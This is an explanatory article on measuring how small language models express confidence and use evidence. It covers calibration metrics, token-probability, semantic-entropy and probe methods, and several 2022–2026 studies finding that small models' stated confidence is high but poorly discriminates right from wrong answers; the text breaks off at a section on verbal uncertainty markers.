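# Measuring how small language models represent uncertainty and use evidence

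## Uncertainty, evidence and how both are scored

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the end and predicting again. This produces a fluent answer to almost any question, including questions the model has no basis for answering. Anyone who relies on the answer will want to know how likely it is to be right, and whether the model's computation or wording indicates that. A related problem arises when a question comes with evidence, such as a document, a hint or someone else's opinion. The model may repeat the evidence accurately but give it too much or too little weight.

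Much of the research on both problems uses small language models, which have up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers publish the parameters, or "weights", of many such models, so anyone with a suitable computer can run them and inspect every step of the computation.

### What counts as small

Small language models have no agreed size limit. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a phone app, applies the term only to models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters.

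*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many parameters different devices can hold. It multiplies the number of parameters by the bytes each one uses, adds a quarter for overhead, and compares the result with the device's usable memory. With parameters compressed to 4 bits, an entry-level phone has room for 3.2 billion and a tablet for 9.6 billion. A high-end consumer graphics card holds 21.8 billion at 8 bits, so a 14-billion-parameter model fits on it easily. Researchers mostly prefer 16 bits, at which the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes, going by the figures in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026). Heavier compression is making parameter count a less reliable guide to the hardware a model needs. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that is compressed to little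 more than one bit per weight, takes up 3.9 gigabytes and runs on a phone.

The practical case for small models is mostly that users can control the data and the model. Clinical notes contain protected health information, and *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) lists the institutional review, contracts and regulatory compliance that a clinic needs before it can send them to an outside server. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), about a university policy assistant that runs on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, adds that a local model is a fixed file, so it behaves as it did when the university checked it, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a model it hosts. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise social scientists to start with small open models for much the same reason, since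 nobody can replicate a finding that depended on a model that is no longer available.

Small models have two further advantages for studying uncertainty. The first is access to their output probabilities and internal states. OpenAI exposed neither for GPT-4 when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, so they had to use an approximation that needs only the text. The second is that small models get things wrong, and a method for telling right answers from wrong ones needs examples of both. In the tests by Lelièvre and colleagues, models that fit on a phone or tablet averaged 47% on questions about English and 24% on questions about Kiswahili, against 91% and 79% for models that need a data centre.

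Small models are also worse at following formatting instructions, which can bias a measurement. In the English test, the scoring program could parse only 97 of Qwen3-1.7B's 137 answers, and 52 of those were right (54%). A second model then deciphered the other 40, and 15 of those were right (38%). If researchers asked this model for a confidence figure and discarded every unreadable reply, they would probably discard a disproportionate share of its errors.

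### From text to token probabilities

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. It adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

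At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model's logits for the answers A, B, C and D to a multiple-choice question are 2, 1, 0 and 0. At T = 1, the formula gives A a token probability of 0.61, B 0.22, and C and D 0.08 each. Raising T to 2 lowers A's probability to 0.43, though A is still the most likely answer.

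### Stated and internal confidence

Stated confidence is what a model writes about how likely its own answer is to be correct. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "897" to the question "What is 952 – 55?" and then writes "Confidence: 61%", or simply "Medium". This method works with any model that produces text, and readers without technical training can understand the result. But the "61%" is a string of predicted tokens, so it need not match the probability that the model assigned to "897".

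Internal confidence is an estimate of whether a model's answer is correct, taken from the model's computation. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available methods into three groups, which differ mainly in the resources they require.

**Token probability** can be measured in a single run. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the option letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the largest as the model's confidence. Open questions are harder because the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false,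 and recording the probability of the token "True", which they call P(True). Although this method involves asking the model about itself, P(True) is a token probability and can differ from any percentage the model would write.

**Agreement across samples** indicates output consistency, meaning how concentrated the model's answers are on a single answer, right or wrong. Researchers run the model several times on one question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced. To compute it, researchers group answers with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. They then take the entropy of the distribution over groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. The entropy is zero if all the answers fall into one group and grows as they spread across groups.

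Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one answer, whereas a measure based on wording would treat them as different. Ten answers that split seven, two and one have a semantic entropy of 0.80 in natural logarithms. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, a right answer had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one 79% of the time. The corresponding figures were about 69% for the entropy of the wordings and 70% for P(True). The grouping step can make mistakes. It once put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, which made a settled answer look uncertain. A more basic limitation is that the method catches only errors that vary between samples. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong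 answer all ten times, with a semantic entropy of zero.

A **probe** is a simple classifier or regression, often a single linear layer, that predicts some property from a hidden state. To predict correctness, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save a hidden state for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to the marks. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) did this with hidden states from two points, directly after the question and after the model had finished its answer. Their models, which had 8 to 14 billion parameters, made almost no errors on the training questions, and a probe trained on so few errors assigns high confidence to everything. So they deliberately damaged copies of the models, trained probes on the copies, and found that these probes gave better-calibrated estimates for the undamaged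 models on hard questions.

A probe adds more when the token probability is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Eusebi and colleagues built a probe from the path that the hidden state takes through the layers and combined it with the token probability. They measured the average error rate as a model answers more and more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Adding the probe lowered this rate from about 50% to 29% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but only from 11.1% to 10.9% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, probes got worse on kinds of question that their training data had not covered.

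### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A language model may spread its probability over several continuations because it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or because of uncertainty in the input or the world, which is called aleatoric. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several lacks a fact. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, so even a model with perfect knowledge would spread its probability over them. Questions can also be ambiguous. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) uses the example "Where is the bank?", which may concern money or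 a river. More training would help a model name the country where Vänern is the largest lake, but the sensible response to the bank question is to ask what the person means.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty using models' internal activations. Nobody has the true distribution of English text, so they used a larger model as a substitute. Where a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was uncertain about the next token and the 65-billion-parameter version was confident, they classed the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. Where both were uncertain, they attributed the uncertainty to the text. Linear probes on small models then predicted which case applied, with an AUROC (a score explained below) above 0.9 on the kind of text used for training and above 0.8 on other kinds, such as computer code. The labels are rough because the large model lacks knowledge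 too, and uncertainty caused by those gaps is wrongly attributed to the text. Still, the result suggests that small models hold more information about the source of their uncertainty than the spread of token probabilities shows.

Most experiments on confidence use questions with a single correct answer, often multiple-choice, which makes scoring simple. But a method that does well on these may do badly on the vague questions people actually type.

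### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is overall.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. In the version of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, one sorts the n answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

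ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It responds to calibration and discrimination together, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

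AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 90% confidence every time would have an ECE of 0.30, because all its answers fall into one group with an accuracy of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one, so the Brier score, which is the average over all 100 answers, is 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

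If the model instead gives 60% confidence for every answer, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because confidence that is the same for all 100 answers cannot separate the correct ones from the errors. Eusebi and colleagues make the same observation, and it is a good reason to distrust any paper that reports only ECE.

Suppose the model states 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and states 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.81. If the model instead states 99% on the first set and 95% on the second, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but calibration is much worse, because the model now states 95% on questions it gets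 right only 30% of the time.

| Stated confidence (60 of 100 answers right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% and 95% on those same two sets | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The model in the last row is more useful than it looks, because anyone with a few hundred marked answers can learn that its "95%" corresponds to about 30% accuracy and correct for it. This kind of correction doesn't help with a model that always gives the same figure.

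ECE depends on how answers are grouped by confidence, so values from different papers are not strictly comparable. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups covering equal ranges of confidence, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of answers.

### Evidence and Bayes' rule

For the use of evidence, the standard of comparison is an ideal observer, a reasoner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

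posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds express belief before the evidence, and posterior odds express belief after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report supports it. Such a report has a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second report copies the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 43%.

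A model that went from 20% to 25% on the first report would have moved in the right direction but underused the evidence, while one that went to 90% would have overused it. Early results mostly concern direction. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and found that the prediction rose when they added a relevant source text and responded sensibly to good and bad hints. It is harder to test whether the prediction rose by the right amount. Ordinary text rarely allows this, because the true likelihood ratio of a newspaper paragraph is unknown, so the cleanest tests use artificial tasks in which the experimenter sets the probabilities.

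The prior needs measuring too. On factual questions it comes from parametric knowledge, which is what the model can answer from its trained weights alone. The way a researcher measures this prior affects how the model's use of evidence is scored. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer but gives it a token probability of 60%, and then receives contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third. An ideal observer that started at 90% would end at 75%, while one that started at 60% would end at 33% and probably change its answer. The researcher therefore has to decide which number represents the model's belief before concluding that it updated too little.

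### Probes, steering and patching

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses that property. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a classifier can exploit any pattern among them, including one that does not affect the output. The probe may also have learned something other than what its designer intended. Kadavath and colleagues warned in a footnote that a predictor of a model's success might simply learn how hard questions are in general. Controls help rule out such shortcuts. Ahdritz and colleagues noticed that small and large models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so a probe could score well by copying the small model's own uncertainty. They trained separate probes within narrow bands of that uncertainty, where the shortcut no longer worked.

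Showing that a property has a causal effect takes an intervention. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states and watches whether the model's behaviour changes. Nikas and colleagues took pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear, and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each layer to obtain a vector v. They then ran the model with an altered hidden state:

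h′ = h + α ρ v / ‖v‖

The factor ρ is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, so α sets the size of the push as a percentage of that length. After each push, Nikas and colleagues asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Adding the vector shifted the model's answer towards "Yes", and more so for ambiguous sentences, though the effect was weak. The comparison with clear sentences is informative because a vector that simply made "Yes" more likely would have shifted both kinds equally. Even so, they do not claim to have found the model's own representation of ambiguity. Their pushes ranged up to twice the length of the hidden state, and a vector of that size can put the model into states that no ordinary text would produce.

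Patching stays closer to the model's normal operation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the second run continue. For example, if copying a state from the run on "The capital of France is" into the run on "The capital of Italy is" makes the model produce "Paris", that state carried information needed for the answer. A null result is harder to interpret, because the information may also have travelled by another route.

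### Early work, 2017 to 2022

Concern about neural networks' confidence predates current language models. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On a standard image-classification task, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while a modern 110-layer network had one of 16.5%. They proposed temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T, chosen to fit a set of held-out examples. This reduced the modern network's ECE to 1.3% without changing its accuracy, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The method is still a common baseline, but it raises or lowers all of a model's confidences together and does little to improve discrimination.

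Two papers from 2022 turned to what a language model can report about its own answers. In May, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem, using its actual success rate on that type of problem as the target. They trained it on addition and subtraction and tested it on other kinds of questions. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidences had a better Brier score than the token probability, 0.22 against 0.37. On multiplication and division, the stated confidences scored worse, 0.155 against 0.104, and did no better than giving the same confidence every time.

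In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration considerably worse. Models further trained on human preferences, as chat assistants are, looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. The paper also introduced P(True) and P(IK), short for "I know", which is a model's trained prediction of whether it will answer a question correctly.

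Larger models did better in the 2022 results, and Lin and colleagues left small models out of their main experiments. They had tried a 7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but it failed at arithmetic so often that it would have been reasonably well calibrated if it had given 0% confidence for every answer. Small models have since become capable enough for their confidence to be worth measuring. In 2026 the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 answered 91.7% of the English questions set by Lelièvre and colleagues, and 51.9% of the Kiswahili ones.

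## Stated confidence in eleven small models

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a number. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, did this with eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, three from Meta's Llama 3 and three from Google's Gemma 3. All ran in compressed form on one laptop. Shen wanted to know whether this number could be used to decide when a small model answers by itself and when it passes the question to a person. That requires higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, and a threshold that keeps errors within a set limit.

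### A letter and a number

The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that popular misconceptions lead people to answer wrongly, such as which US state produces the most peaches (California, though many people would say Georgia). A single prompt asked for the letter of an option and a whole-number confidence, separated by a comma. Each of the eleven models answered 1,471 questions from ARC and 817 from TruthfulQA, for a total of 25,168 predictions. Shen set aside 200 questions from each test for fitting corrections and reported results on the rest.

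A strict program first checked the replies and accepted only those in the exact format. A more lenient program then searched the rejected replies for a clear letter and number. If it found only a letter, the answer counted towards accuracy but not calibration. Ten models followed the format in more than 96% of replies. Llama3.2-1B did so in 27.7%, and the lenient program raised that model's share of replies with a usable confidence figure to 71.6%. Its calibration results therefore leave out more than a quarter of its replies, which may well be worse than the rest.

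In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. Shen therefore shuffled each question's options in a fixed, repeatable way, after which "A" was right 203 times (24.8%). The wording of the options may also give answers away, and shuffling doesn't change that. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The smallest models did not exploit such cues, since they scored at or below chance, but the larger ones may have.

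### High confidence at every size

The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in all 22 combinations of model and test, but accuracy varied far more. On ARC, accuracy rose from 33.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 91.8% for the largest, while ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that all the models state, not because they were more cautious. Results on TruthfulQA, where every model was less accurate, show that calibration worsens when accuracy falls and confidence stays high. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 87.9% on ARC to 69.2% on TruthfulQA, and its ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.211.

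| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
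| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.640 |

Stated confidence discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers in almost every case. AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, and 16 of the 22 values were within 0.05 of 0.5, the level expected from guessing. With this many questions, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.02 or 0.03, so the values slightly below 0.5 probably don't mean that models were more confident when they were wrong. High accuracy didn't guarantee good discrimination. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and had a respectable ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509. Checking its low-confidence answers would find its roughly 137 errors about as well as checking answers at random.

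The same near-constant confidence appears on open trivia questions. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered hypotheses and asked seven models 524 questions. Shen also tested three of these models. On average, 91.7% of the confidence figures were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a figure below 50. AUROC was between 0.527 and 0.683. Cacioli also tried a scale of ten verbal categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but most of the models then stopped answering the trivia questions properly, and their accuracy fell from 59–76% to below 5%.

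Prompt wording may explain part of the problem. In a small check, Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA and found much the same overconfidence, with AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58. Shen concluded that the overconfidence comes from the models and not from one prompt. However, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how models respond to varied prompts, found that with one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure in only 0.2% of its replies on one dataset.

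### What recalibration can repair

Shen used the 200 marked questions from each test to fit several formulas that correct the stated confidence. Two of them first convert the stated confidence c into log-odds, logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The sigmoid function σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T. Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope a and adds a constant b:

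temperature scaling: ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

A stated confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, so T = 10 gives 0.22, or a probability of 55%, and T = 100 gives a probability of 50.5%. No positive value of T takes the probability below 50%. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −3.27 gives log-odds of −1.07, or a probability of 25.5%.

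This limit applies to any model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. The proof takes four steps:

1. If c is above ½, its log-odds are positive.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive, and the sigmoid turns positive log-odds into a probability above ½. So every corrected confidence is above ½, and their average is too.
3. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. In the overall averages, overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel underconfidence in another. ECE adds up the size of each group's gap, so nothing cancels.
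4. The corrected ECE is therefore greater than ½ minus the accuracy, whatever T is.

Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the ARC questions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below a floor of 0.245 (½ minus accuracy). Its ECE was 0.687 with its stated confidence, 0.262 with the best temperature and 0.030 with Platt scaling. In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was 100, the highest in Shen's search. Shen reports that all eight ended within one percentage point of the floor. By the paper's accuracies, only five were that close, and Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA was three points above it. This discrepancy doesn't affect the proof, which only establishes that ECE cannot go below the floor.

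Platt scaling was much better than temperature scaling where the limit applied. Elsewhere the two methods were closer, and temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six of the 22 combinations. Both methods slightly worsened Qwen2.5-14B's calibration on ARC, which was already good.

The improvement for Gemma3-1B is less useful than it looks. Its accuracy of 25.5% is about what guessing would give, since most ARC questions have four options. The corrected confidence is close to that accuracy on average, but its AUROC of 0.516 means it hardly helps in choosing which answers to keep.

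Neither formula can improve discrimination. Temperature scaling always keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, and so does Platt scaling when the slope a is positive, as it was in all 22 fits. AUROC therefore stays the same. Thresholds don't work any better either. If correction turns 90% into 60%, keeping answers at 60% or more selects the same answers, with the same errors, as keeping those at 90% or more did before. Shen also tried isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Its ECE was similar, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, and no threshold can separate answers that now share a level.

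After recalibration, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, but only for the model and test that supplied the marked answers. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations of model and test that temperature scaling could handle, one shared temperature gave an average ECE of 0.157. A separate temperature for each test barely helped (0.155), while one for each combination reduced the average to 0.072.

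### Certifying when a model may answer

Suppose a clinic accepts an error rate of up to 20% among the answers a model gives by itself. It could pick the confidence threshold that meets this limit on 200 marked questions, but the error rate on those 200 might be low by chance. Shen therefore used the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard way to find the highest true error rate compatible with an observed number of errors. For k errors among n answers above the threshold, the bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. If the bound is within the limit, Shen certifies the threshold. The certificate assumes that future questions resemble the marked ones.

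If a model makes 16 errors in 200 answers, its observed error rate is 8% and the bound is about 11.9%. But the clinic would normally try many thresholds and keep the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. Shen corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each is allowed 0.25%, and the bound rises to about 14.9%. This model would pass with a 20% budget but fail with a 10% one. To pass at 10% with all 200 answers kept, it could make at most eight errors.

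Three of the 22 combinations received a certificate at a 20% budget, and none did at 10%. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the questions, with an actual error rate of 8.1% on the test set, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3%, with an error rate of 10.8%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 43.6% of the questions, with an error rate of 14.2%.

Stated confidence contributed very little to the two ARC certificates. The models passed because they rarely got the questions wrong. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on the whole ARC test was 8.2%, and the confidence threshold lowered it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Confidence made a real difference only on TruthfulQA, where using it to send more than half the questions to a person cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

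The results also depend on which 200 questions were in the calibration set. Gemma3-12B was more accurate on ARC than Qwen2.5-7B but received no certificate. With 20 thresholds and all 200 answers kept, a model with 24 errors would pass at a 20% budget and one with 25 would fail. Gemma3-12B's test accuracy implies about 22 errors in 200, so a few extra errors by chance could have made it fail. A larger calibration set would fix this and would probably allow some models to pass at 10%.

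More calibration data would not help if it came from a different task. Shen took thresholds that met the 20% limit on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA without recalibration. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Why another study found small models reliable

A month after Shen's paper, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026). They compared three small models with two large ones on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. The models wrote answers in free text, and a 120-billion-parameter model marked them. Most of the confidence scores were versions of P(True), with "yes" and "no" in place of "true" and "false". Some variants sampled four answers and had the model choose among them first, or added "None of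 the above" as an option.

The table gives each model's AUROC with the best of nine methods.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (size not public) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (about 4 billion) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Ministral-3-3B got about 20% of the medical questions right, against 45% for GPT-4.1, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-4.1's did. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that reliable self-evaluation doesn't require a highly capable model.

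The comparison has weaknesses. Choosing the best of nine methods on the same questions used for the score makes every figure somewhat too high. In six of the fifteen cases, the best method was the likelihood of the answer's own tokens rather than self-evaluation. The small models also look good partly because a large one, GPT-OSS-120B, did unusually badly, scoring about 0.50 on plain P(True) for all three datasets. On TruthfulQA, the only test the two studies share, the smallest model was clearly the weakest. Still, most of these values are well above Shen's.

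Kapikiran and colleagues report the same score as Shen, AUROC, so the choice of score doesn't explain the gap. They call it "Calibration-AUC", which makes the two papers sound more opposed than they are, because the score measures discrimination rather than calibration.

The low AUROCs in Shen's study are probably due in good part to the use of stated confidence as the signal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) applied a true-or-false token check to ARC and TruthfulQA, using two of the models Shen tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the check's AUROC was 0.886 on ARC and 0.667 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.579 and 0.581 for stated confidence in Shen's study. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the check's AUROC was 0.765 and 0.548, compared with 0.492 and 0.495.

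However, the two studies judged different answers. In Phalod's study, a program picked the option whose text had the highest average token probability, instead of having the model write a letter. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was right on only 60% of ARC questions, compared with 88% in Shen's study. The model probably would not have made many of these errors if asked directly, which makes them easy to catch. The check also failed for some models. On TruthfulQA, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama scored 0.363, so it rated its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

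How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers also depends on the task. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for short free-text answers with a stated probability. Average AUROC over four datasets was 0.702, far better than Shen's results for models of that size. The models were still overconfident, stating an average confidence of 91% on right answers and 81% on wrong ones, but the difference was large enough to be useful.

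Kim and Kang also calculated token probabilities for the same answers. When they used the prompt that had produced the answer, AUROC was 0.757, slightly better than for the stated number. When they placed the answer after the bare question instead, AUROC fell to 0.568. Most of this change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. The prompt used to calculate token probabilities can therefore determine which signal scores better, and many papers don't mention which prompt they used.

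Both the signal and the task seem to contribute, but nobody has yet separated their effects cleanly on Shen's eleven models. Free-text answers alone are not enough for good results, since Cacioli's trivia questions were also open-ended and Cacioli tested three of the same models as Kim and Kang, though the prompts and model compression differed. Size may also matter more for stated numbers than for token probabilities. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), the AUROC of stated confidence generally rose with size across models from 4 to 120 billion parameters. These results don't show what a model's hidden states contain, or how well it could state its confidence if trained to.

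### Confidence before a task

A model's confidence in a finished answer helps a user decide whether to accept it, while an estimate made before starting could save the effort of a hopeless attempt. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), models had to complete computing tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing code, by typing commands into a terminal. Before each task, the researchers showed the model only the instructions and asked it to estimate its probability of success. They averaged five replies and compared the average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts.

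On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that other researchers trained further on terminal tasks, overestimated by 22 points, and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 by 13. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

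The two small models show the same pattern as Shen's. Qwen3.5-9B's average prediction was about 80%, against an actual success rate of 42%, and Tmax-9B's was about 77%, against 55%. These average predictions are the success rates plus the overestimates. Training reduced the model's overconfidence mostly by making it better at the tasks. On the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B's average prediction fell to about 63%, but its success rate fell further, to 22%.

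The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.21 for GLM-5.2. All three models would have scored better by stating their own average success rate before every task, which would have given about 0.24, 0.25 and 0.20. The predictions may still rank tasks usefully once their level is corrected, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure the ranking.

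### What a model means by "I think"

In conversation, people rarely give percentages and instead say "I think" or "probably", as do chat models. If a model uses such words consistently, a user could learn what they mean, even if the model uses them differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. Five of the models were small, from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama-3.1-8B.

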